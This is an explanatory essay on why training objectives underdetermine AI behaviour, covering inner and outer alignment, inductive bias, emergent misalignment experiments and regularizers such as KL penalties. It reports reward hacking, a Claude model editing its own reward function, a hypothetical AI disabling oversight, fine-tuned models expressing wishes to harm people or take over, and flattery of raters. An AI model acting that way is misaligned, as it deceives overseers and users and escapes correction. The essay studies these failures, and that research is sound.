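A reward function, too, affects training only through the states it is computed on. This is easy to miss because a reward function is often a program that can return a number for any state, whereas labels exist only for photos that somebody has labeled. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The reward program would have returned the correct number on a level with the coin somewhere else, but nobody ran it on such a level during training.

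Suppose two reward functions agree at every step the agent takes in training, and both runs start from the same random seed. The first rewards are equal, so the first updates are equal. The agents then take the same next actions and earn the same rewards, and this repeats until training ends. The two runs produce identical agents, even if the reward functions differ greatly on states that neither agent visited.

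The reward function's values on inputs outside the training data begin to matter once something computes them. Some systems use the reward function after deployment to score possible plans, which makes it part of the deployed system. Developers can also compute these values by extending training to new levels, but this changes the training data.

### Wentworth's argument and the replies

AI safety researchers often split the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing an objective that matches what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting a model that pursues that objective. Inner alignment originally referred to mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Many people now use the term more loosely, and would say that the coin agent had a good reward function but failed at inner alignment.

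John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, rejects this way of sorting failures. Suppose training is a search for the policy with the highest expected reward on the training distribution, and the policy it finds behaves badly in use. If that policy was optimal in training, the objective and its data are at fault, because a bad policy could earn the maximum reward. If it wasn't optimal, the search failed. Wentworth would reserve the term "inner alignment" for the second case, and especially for models that exploit weaknesses in the search.

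Wentworth illustrates the difference with evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce the fitness of ancestors who had no access to it. Its use today is an outer failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment is a poor proxy for fitness now. Masturbation is an inner failure, because it was always available and presumably reduced fitness slightly, so a more thorough optimizer would have removed it.

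The argument is valid, but it depends on Wentworth's very demanding definition, which counts an objective as outer-aligned only if every system that does well in training also does well in use. By the equal-loss argument, hardly any objective meets it when the class of models is flexible and the new inputs differ from the training inputs. One commenter complained that this would in practice make every problem an outer alignment problem. Wentworth replied that the training environment needn't be identical to the real one, since an architecture can be robust to the changes that matter, and gave methods that learn causal structure as an example. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the architecture for robustness that the loss doesn't provide.

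Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the inner/outer distinction, instead calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and infinite data, behaves well. Wentworth objected that infinite data can still come from the wrong distribution. Defenders of the definition explained that they meant data covering every input the model would ever receive, in training or in use. Nobody could collect such data, but assuming they exist removes any role for inductive bias.

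Wentworth thought that even this was not enough. Suppose a model has to detect cancer from MRI scans. With infinite data, the same image would appear many times, sometimes from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. For example, suppose 30% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, but 60% do in the clinic. A model that learns the best single answer for the training data, "no cancer", will be wrong for 60% of these patients in the clinic, however many times it has seen the image. Wentworth added that real learners treat many different images as if they were the same, so the problem doesn't depend on exact repeats.

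The defenders answered that they could assume each input has one correct output, because they wanted a definition that sets generalization aside. The assumption serves that purpose, but the MRI example shows that covering every input is not enough, because the proportions also have to be right.

A maze example from the same discussion shows that whether a failure is called outer or inner can depend on a line of code that had no effect on the agent. In training, every exit door is red. One developer rewards the agent for reaching red objects, and another rewards it for reaching the exit. If the agent then pursues red objects in mazes with blue exits, most people would call this an outer alignment failure in the first case, since the reward is wrong for those mazes, and an inner alignment failure in the second. Yet if the exit is the only red object in each training maze, the two developers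 get identical rewards throughout training and, with the same seed, identical agents.

Wentworth later added an update that accepts the other side's usage and restates the claim as saying that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together imply an aligned system. Under this restatement, the two sides disagree mostly about how to classify generalization error, and they agree that the objective alone doesn't prevent it.

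Rewards for behavior in training also can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behavior there. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) describes three AIs that could all behave the same way in training: one that wants reward, one that wants long-term power and cooperates in training to get it, and one with a jumble of habits tuned to the training tasks. Once deployed, the AI that wants power might disable oversight when it got the chance.

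### Shared parameters

A neural network processes every input with the same weights, so an update that improves its answer on one photo also changes its answers on others, including photos it has never received. The loss therefore seems to affect behavior on inputs it is never computed on.

Training does change a model's outputs on inputs the loss is never computed on, and this is compatible with the equal-loss argument. That argument concerns which models differ in loss, and doesn't imply that outputs on other inputs stay fixed during training. We still need to explain why those outputs change in one direction rather than another.

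Two models each have a single weight w. One computes w × x and the other w × x². Both start at w = 0 and train on one example, with label 2 at x = 1. At x = 1 both models output w, so they have the same loss and the same gradient at every step, and both end at w = 2. At x = 3 the first outputs 6 and the second 18. Training changed both outputs, but they differ only because the models have different formulas.

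For a network, a small gradient step on input x changes the output at another input x′ by approximately:

change in f(x′) ≈ −η × ℓ′ × K(x′, x)

Here η is the step size and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at x. K(x′, x), the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the gradients of the outputs at x′ and x with respect to the weights, and it measures how closely the two outputs depend on the same weights. The loss enters through ℓ′, which depends only on the output and label at x, while K depends on the architecture and the current weights. In the example above, K(3, 1) is 3 for the first model and 9 for the second, which is why their answers at x = 3 differ so much.

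Parameter sharing is thus one way inductive bias operates, so the objection only adds detail to the argument's conclusion. The objection does refute a cruder claim sometimes drawn from the argument, that the choice of loss makes no difference outside the training data. Changing a label, an example's weight or the shape of ℓ changes the updates, which change behavior everywhere.

### Turner's chisel

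Alex Turner builds a view of training on this last point in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Turner compares a loss to a chisel because it supplies a series of updates that carve patterns of computation into a network. The loss doesn't have to describe the intended result, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, only because this leads the dog toward standing.

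The usual approach requires an objective that correctly scores every plan a very capable AI could think of, and an AI that cares only about that score. If Turner is right, neither is necessary. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective would give some inputs high scores for reasons unrelated to what the designers wanted, and an AI devoted to the score would search for those inputs. On this view, it would be better to ask which updates produce an AI that cares about the right things than to worry about what the loss would be in situations where nobody computes it.

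An earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), applies the equal-loss argument to the expectation that training on reward produces an AI that wants reward. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favors pursuing reward.

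The tie is also a problem for Turner, because it gives no reason to rule out the desire for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the counterargument that a simple learning algorithm with no notion of reward can produce a network that models its environment and plans to get reward. Evolution similarly produced people who plan, though it had no model of the world itself.

Language models have made the question more pressing, since they often exploit flaws in the tests that determine their reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replies that these models find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic researchers gradually nudged a Claude model toward editing its own reward function, it did so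 in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the essay partly disagreed, arguing that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, seemed bent on "solving the task" in ways that training had never explicitly rewarded, and that what it counted as solving the task was closer to the reward than to what people meant. Turner's view has also changed somewhat since 2022, and now allows that reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward, because language models already know what reward is before that training begins.

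The harder objection is that Turner's view of training as a chisel is only as useful as our ability to predict what training will produce. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the ordinary view, that training simply finds models with high reward, to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. The ordinary view does make rough predictions, such as that a model with a low loss across many varied environments will probably do well in similar ones. Turner doesn't expect a precise theory of how updates produce values to arrive in time, but argues that people who want a model devoted to its objective would also need to know which updates produce one.

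## How inductive bias decides what the loss leaves open

Several models can achieve the same loss, and developers need to know which one training will produce. That depends on inductive bias, which has at least four sources: the architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates), and whatever the network learned in earlier training.

### Where the bias comes from

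Some functions are much harder for one architecture to learn than for another. In a parity task, the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, so flipping any one of those bits changes the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with plainer networks on parity tasks under identical conditions. Its results agree with an earlier finding that transformers are so strongly biased toward simple functions that they fail to learn from some noisy datasets.

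Smaller design choices also matter, such as the activation function, which is the fixed curve each unit in a network applies to its input. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the choice of curve changed how strongly a network favored simple functions, and then searches for curves that improve generalization.

The optimizer can also weaken this preference. Sharpness-aware minimization searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which transformers trained this way learn the patterns in their data at more even rates than under ordinary gradient descent, and so favor the simplest patterns less.

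Earlier training is probably the most important source of inductive bias in language models, but it is expensive to vary. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) therefore used small models and artificial tasks, each with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version. Four models differed only in how much of their pretraining data was misaligned, from 32.5% to 100%. All four were then trained on the aligned versions, and after that on the misaligned version of a narrow task. For tasks that were hard to learn, how far misaligned behavior spread to other tasks seemed to depend on how much of it was in the pretraining data, despite the aligned training in between.

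### Evidence for a bias toward simple functions

The best-known inductive bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions when complicated ones fit the data equally well. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed it as the reason networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on held-out data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the bias.

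In one experiment, neural networks learned functions that answer yes or no to each seven-bit input. There are 2⁷ = 128 such inputs and 2¹²⁸ such functions. Each network trained on 64 of the inputs and had to predict the answers for the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple.

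To measure the bias before any training, Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often. The probability of a function f was at most roughly

P(f) ≈ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) measures how poorly the function's list of 128 answers compresses. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are vastly more complicated functions than simple ones. In an ordinary network the two effects nearly cancel, which leaves simple functions with a reasonable share of the total probability.

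The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complicated ones. These networks made far more mistakes than the original ones when the correct function was simple. Both kinds of network did badly when the correct function was very complicated.

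This is strong evidence that simplicity bias helps networks predict held-out data, but it doesn't show that the bias favors the intended rule when the training data leave out a whole type of case. The white-pixel rule is also simple, probably simpler than any rule that recognizes dogs.

### Simple for which learner?

Goodman's "grue" showed that simplicity depends on the language in which one measures it. For a neural network, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, replace the language with the learner itself. A rule counts as simple if that learner can pick it up from few examples. They train the learner on growing amounts of data and add up the extra prediction error it makes before it has mastered the rule. The total, in bits, is the rule's cost L. On their theory, the network will use the rule with the lowest

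total cost = L + N × D

where N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule needs because it predicts the labels imperfectly.

Suppose the white-pixel rule takes 100 bits to describe and the dog rule takes 1,000. If a few huskies in the training photos stand on grass, the white-pixel rule might need an extra 0.3 bits per photo on average. The dog rule then needs fewer bits in total once there are more than (1,000 − 100) / 0.3 = 3,000 photos. But if every husky stands on snow, D is zero for both rules, and the white-pixel rule needs fewer bits however many photos there are.

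Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. In one version, the digit's color also roughly indicated the answer. Networks trained on little data relied on color, and networks trained on more data switched to shape. In another version, small watermarks indicated the answer better than shape did, but using them required memorizing many patterns. Here the networks used shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more, so extra data eventually made them less reliable on new kinds of image. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

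The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which features the network could use and trained separate networks on each one to measure how hard it was to learn. Nobody can list the rules a large language model might learn in the same way.

Pretraining is also important in this theory. A network that has already learned to recognize animals needs few further examples to learn "husky", so it may need far fewer than 1,000 additional bits to encode the dog rule. Without pretraining, a simple answer to a hard problem deserves suspicion. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a bias against simple solutions to problems that have gone unsolved for decades, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features.

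### Bias against a better-fitting model

Inductive bias can do more than break ties. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe how a learner can favor a simple model over a more complicated one that fits the data better. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. For n training examples, the odds in favor of the simpler model are approximately

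ln(odds) ≈ c × ln n − g × n

Here g is how much higher the simpler model's average loss is, and c is how much more complex the better-fitting model is, in a measure related to the number of parameters it effectively uses. If c = 10 and g = 0.01, the simpler model is favored until the number of examples, n, reaches about 9,100. The better-fitting model is eventually favored because the simpler model's complexity advantage grows only with the logarithm of n, while the gap in total loss grows in proportion to n.

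Training might produce different behavior even if the intended behavior is the objective's unique optimum. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is a particular danger for human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A cruder rule might give the right answer on nearly all training examples and be much simpler to learn.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, and gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. The paper cites one experiment with small transformers in which training first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized. The simpler solution was better in that case, and no experiment in the paper shows training settling on a simplified version of human values.

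### Counting the goals that fit

AI safety researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Those who are more worried often rely on a counting argument: a huge number of goals would produce good behavior in training, but designers intended only a few of them, so training will probably produce an unintended one.

As stated, the argument also implies that neural networks can't generalize at all, because almost all of the 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit Mingard and colleagues' training sets give useless answers on the remaining inputs. Training doesn't sample functions uniformly, which is why networks do generalize, and it doesn't sample goals uniformly either.

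Critics of the argument add that deep learning is surprisingly regular. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that paths of low loss connect the networks produced by separate training runs, and Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that separately trained networks can learn internal representations so similar that one network can reuse another's. Training assistants on a written list of principles also works fairly well, which would be hard to explain if each run produced an arbitrary goal. But two networks connected by a path of low loss can still disagree on unusual inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests suggest.

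A better counting argument weights each goal by how readily the learner would find it. The conclusion then depends on whether the intended goal has a large share of the weight. Consistent results across runs don't settle this, since every run could learn the white-pixel rule instead of the intended one. Paul Christiano likewise complains that neural networks' priors may differ from the priors people would choose.

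The best argument that developers don't have to spell out every detail of human values is that a model may get them from pretraining. A language model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text about honesty, kindness and what people want from an assistant, so these concepts may be easy for it to use. But training data never reward exactly what the developers intended. If human raters tend to like flattery, a model that aims to please raters will score slightly better than one that aims to help them, and pleasing people is also a concept that a model learns well from pretraining.

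Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the pessimistic view, argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The strongest version of the argument starts from a difference in feedback. Understanding the world and planning well help with almost any task, so even a poorly designed training environment tends to teach them. After training, the results of a model's actions also expose mistakes in its beliefs and plans. A coding agent with a false belief about a software library will get an error message and can correct it. An agent that has learned to flatter its users gets no such message, and it has no reason to remove the habit unless it already wants to be the kind of assistant its developers intended.

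The asymmetry seems real​, but it doesn't show how large the initial error in a model's goals will be.

The coin agent fits Soares's claim because it kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that further fine-tuning easily undoes current safety training, which suggests that safety training changes models less deeply than pretraining does.

### Emergent misalignment

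Fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples is a more direct test, because the loss covers only one kind of request. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. In some answers, the model expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code didn't do this.

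The insecure code fits at least two rules: write insecure code when asked for code, or behave badly whatever the request. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterward for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, and it means the model had not fully adopted the broad rule either.

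Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code, with two seeds each. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings and counted a model as affected only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were affected with both seeds. Three others were affected with only one seed, so whether a model learns a narrow or a broad rule can depend on the seed.

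Models could also learn the narrow rule before becoming broadly misaligned. In one run, the largest model had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40 with no significant sign of broader misalignment, which then rose sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

This didn't work for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became broadly misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and no run had a stopping point that kept 90% of the skill. Medical advice is much closer than code to questions about harm and safety, so some of this misalignment may be the trained behavior itself rather than a surprising generalization from it.

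Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which set how large the updates are at each stage of training. None of the schedules (29, according to the workshop abstract) combined a similar or lower training loss with better behavior on other questions. With only 24 test questions, some runs seemed to score up to 19 points out of 100 higher on behavior than others despite a lower loss. The largest such gap shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points with 200 or more questions, which suggests that most of it had been noise.

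The search covered one model, one dataset and one kind of design choice, so it doesn't show that a narrow solution is impossible. But together with the medical results, it suggests that the effects of training on bad advice are harder to keep narrow than those of training on bad code.

Some of the damage may also come from forgetting, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new examples are harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-rated answers from an online chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Comparisons with a harmless dataset, such as secure code, are therefore important.

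Both sides of the counting dispute can find support in these results. The models' bad behavior was related to the bad examples, so the goals they picked up weren't arbitrary. But inductive bias led some of them to a broader rule than their developers had asked for, and larger models were more susceptible.

### Predicting where misbehavior will spread

If inductive bias is regular enough, developers should be able to predict its effects before training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict them from a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged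 −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works on a single prompt, because the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Distance also did not predict the effect of paraphrasing a prompt or adding a random token to it, although these changes could alter the answers greatly.

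Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Most of the test questions resemble requests for advice, so this result fits the idea that behavior spreads to similar prompts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly found that the effect of training on liberal or conservative conversations faded as questions became less related to them.

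Many researchers instead explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on an evil persona it learned from human writing. Li and colleagues dispute this because models they instructed, rather than fine-tuned, to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness. Their result shows that fine-tuning and instructions have different effects, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning makes an evil persona more likely on some prompts than on others.

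Zhang and colleagues also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers to different questions would be. Their statistical models explained 20% to 50% of the variation, which is well above chance but leaves at least half unexplained.

A language model can also make the prediction. In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues showed a model a few examples from a dataset and trained it to give the answers that a copy fine-tuned on the whole dataset would give. They used 100 areas of advice and held out half for testing. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted the level of misalignment better than simpler methods, while one with 0.5 billion failed. The researchers couldn't test the approach on truly surprising generalization because they couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

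### Using bias as a design tool

Daniel Tan proposes a research program on these questions in *Understanding and controlling LLM generalization*. Tan uses the term "generalization propensities" for the policies that language models tend to learn when several achieve a similar loss. To test a propensity, researchers train a model on a narrow signal and measure some broader trait, as in experiments on emergent misalignment. They would collect many such tests, then see which changes to training shift the results. These changes could include filtering the pretraining data, training a model to have a particular character, and using inoculation prompts. Other researchers have tried penalties against emergent misalignment.

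This program directly studies traits developers care about, such as whether a model will deceive its users, which are hard to predict from results about seven-bit functions or colored digits. But developers may not be able to learn from a collection of tests why a change works, or whether it will still work on a larger model.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a deeper theory for this reason. They argue that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, that the data shape the network's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the network generalizes. Developers can control the data and measure the behavior, but they know little about the steps between. Among other remedies, the researchers propose "patterning", in which developers would learn which patterns in the data produce which structures and choose the data accordingly. They compare this situation to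 that of early steam engines, which people built by trial and error until higher pressures made accidents common and a theory of heat necessary.

The paper also considers the objections that trial and error may be enough and that a full theory may be out of reach. So far, trial and error has produced more usable results than theory has. A developer can fine-tune on a small scale, compare the model with one trained on harmless data, and stop early or lower the learning rate if the behavior spreads. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three quarters of the misalignment by using a much lower learning rate, with little loss of coding skill.

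Such checks find only the problems that developers measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and 13 harmful datasets for eight kinds of bad behavior, and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. The predictions from activations have the same limitation, since they rank prompts by the risk of a failure that researchers already know to look for. Developers can't yet use them to predict which unwanted trait a model will learn from a new dataset.

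## Regularizers that favor one model over another

Developers who don't want to depend on a learner's own bias can add a preference to the objective. A regularizer is a term that favors some models over others for reasons other than their fit to the labels. With a regularizer, the training objective becomes

L(θ) + λ × Ω(θ)

where L is the average loss, Ω is the penalty and λ sets the penalty's strength. The most common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which favors models with small weights. The penalty can break ties that the loss leaves, but developers still have to find one that favors the model they want.

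### A penalty as a prior

Bayes' rule gives another way to read the penalty. If L is the average log loss over n examples, then n × L(θ) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all the labels together. How plausible θ is once the data are in depends on this probability and on the prior p(θ). Minus the logarithm of that plausibility is

n × L(θ) − ln p(θ) + constant

Dividing by n gives a loss plus a penalty, with λΩ(θ) in place of −ln p(θ) / n. Minimizing this sum therefore finds the most plausible parameters under a prior proportional to exp(−nλΩ(θ)). If Ω is the sum of squared weights, this prior is a bell curve centered on zero for each weight.

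Suppose there are 1,000 photos, λ is 0.001, and the dog rule's penalty is 2 lower than the white-pixel rule's. The prior then favors the dog rule by e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. If the dog rule's penalty is instead 2 higher, the prior favors the white-pixel rule by the same odds.

The parallel with Bayesian inference is loose in practice. Developers usually pick λ by trying several values, without stating any prior belief. Training also returns a single set of parameters, whereas a strict Bayesian would average the predictions of all plausible parameter settings.

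### Two features that always agree

A model with two weights shows what a penalty contributes. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the animal in a photo looks like a husky and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ is 1 if the lower half of the photo is white and 0 if it isn't. The label is 1 for huskies and 0 for other dogs. In every training photo, x₁ and x₂ are equal.

The model predicts w₁ + w₂ for a training husky and 0 for any other training dog, so the squared error is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (3, −2) all satisfy this. A husky on grass has the features (1, 0), so the model predicts w₁ for it, and the loss does not determine w₁.

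A small penalty on both squared weights makes training favor the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂² among these solutions. Substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ gives w₁² + (1 − w₁)², which is lowest at w₁ = 1/2. A penalty on w₂² alone is lowest at w₂ = 0, where w₁ = 1.

| Penalty | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for a husky on grass (1, 0) | Prediction for another dog on snow (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any pair that adds up to 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
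| w₁² + w₂² | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₂² | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| w₁² | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Only the penalty on w₂ gives the right answer for both new photos. The developer who chose it already knew that snow doesn't make a dog a husky, information the photos don't contain. The penalty on w₁ would suit someone who wanted a snow detector.

The effect of penalizing both weights equally depends on the units of the features. If the developer records white pixels on a scale from 0 to 10, the loss requires w₁ + 10w₂ = 1, and the weights with the smallest sum of squares are w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. The prediction for a husky on grass drops from 0.5 to about 0.01, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the prediction.

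A penalty can also favor a model that the learner would have reached anyway. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) changes both weights equally at every step, so it reaches (1/2, 1/2) without a penalty. Some penalties don't break the tie. The sum of the absolute weights, another common choice, is 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point between them.

A real image network has no single weight for snow, so developers can't write an equivalent of the w₂ penalty and have to penalize something they can measure instead.

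### Staying close to a reference model

One thing developers can measure is how far fine-tuning has changed a language model's outputs. They keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, the reference model, and compare the two models' probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ q(t) × ln(q(t) / p(t))

Here q(t) is the new model's probability for token t, p(t) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If fine-tuning raises the probability of one token from 1% to 50% and shrinks the others in proportion, the divergence is about 1.6.

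In reinforcement learning, this penalty has a simple effect on ties. For a given prompt, the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

Two answers that earn the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Suppose a coding model can pass a test by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in the test. If the reference model was 20 times as likely to solve the problem as to exploit the flaw, the best policy under the penalty is too. The reference model serves as the prior, so this helps only if that model already behaved well. If it tended to flatter users, the penalty preserves that tendency in the same way.

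The formula for the KL penalty covers only training prompts. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) computes the penalty on the same examples as the loss. This is convenient, but it means the equal-loss argument applies to the penalty too. Two models that agree on every training prompt have the same KL penalty, however much they differ elsewhere. Any effect on other prompts must come through the shared weights. Developers could also compute the divergence on unrelated prompts, since it needs no labels.

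### Testing the KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly bad answers: insecure code, and harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. They then asked the model 24 general questions (eight in three formats each) and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers for alignment and coherence.

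The evaluation also included 30 held-out questions from each dataset to test whether the model had still learned what the examples taught. A defense that stopped all learning would also prevent emergent misalignment, but it would be useless to customers.

Two of their defenses are penalties, the KL penalty with λ = 0.1 and LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. They compared these with three defenses that don't change the loss formula. During training, preventive steering adds a "persona vector", a pattern of activations typical of evil answers, so that the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the bad examples. An inoculation prompt does something similar with an instruction to be evil. The third defense mixes in good answers from a general dataset, equal to 5% of the training data. In its best version, the researchers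 selected answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals.

The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
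| Activation penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good answers | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good answers | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed about 92% of the broad misalignment and 46% of the narrow kind. It therefore pushed the model toward the narrower of the two rules that fit the examples, rather than slowing all learning equally. But the selected good answers, which are extra data rather than a penalty, did better on both measures.

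LDIFS also keeps the model close to the same reference, yet it surprisingly made almost no difference. The effect of keeping a model close to the original therefore depends on how developers measure distance. It may also depend on how strongly they apply the regularizer, since the researchers found these methods very sensitive to their settings. Each score in the table comes from a single run, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed a broadly similar pattern.

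### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty depends on how unlikely a new answer was under the reference model, not on whether the answer is harmful. The same λ can barely affect a mildly unusual answer but greatly reduce the probability of a very unusual one. Suppose every training example calls for the same next token and λ is 0.1. If the reference model gave that token a probability of 1%, the sum of log loss and penalty is lowest when the new model gives it 99.6%. If the reference model gave it a probability of one in a million, the sum is lowest at about 69%.

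Kaczér and colleagues built a harmless task to test for this. The model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On the version with normal symbols, the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

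The KL penalty helped slightly on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that the model had probably seen little of. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty, and the advantage held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with other seeds. Perhaps learning an unfamiliar language conflicts less with what the model already does than reading a plus sign as "times". Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hurt real customers.

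Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school math problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defense and to 87.7% with a KL penalty. The persona vector had performed well in the table, but here accuracy fell to 38.3% when it was applied at the strength used in the main experiment.

### Penalties across training environments

A reference model helps only if an earlier version of the model already behaved well. Around 2020, many researchers tried to get the missing information by comparing data from several sources instead. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed the best-known penalty based on such comparisons. Their example uses photos of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in photos from one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in photos from another, the link between cows and grass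 varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape presumably stays the same. Developers normally lose this information by shuffling all their photos together.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the sources apart and calls them environments. The model consists of a part Φ that turns an input into features and a classifier w that turns features into a prediction. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the method is to

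minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e

Grass fails this condition, because the best classifier would trust it more in the second country than in the first. The condition is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)²]

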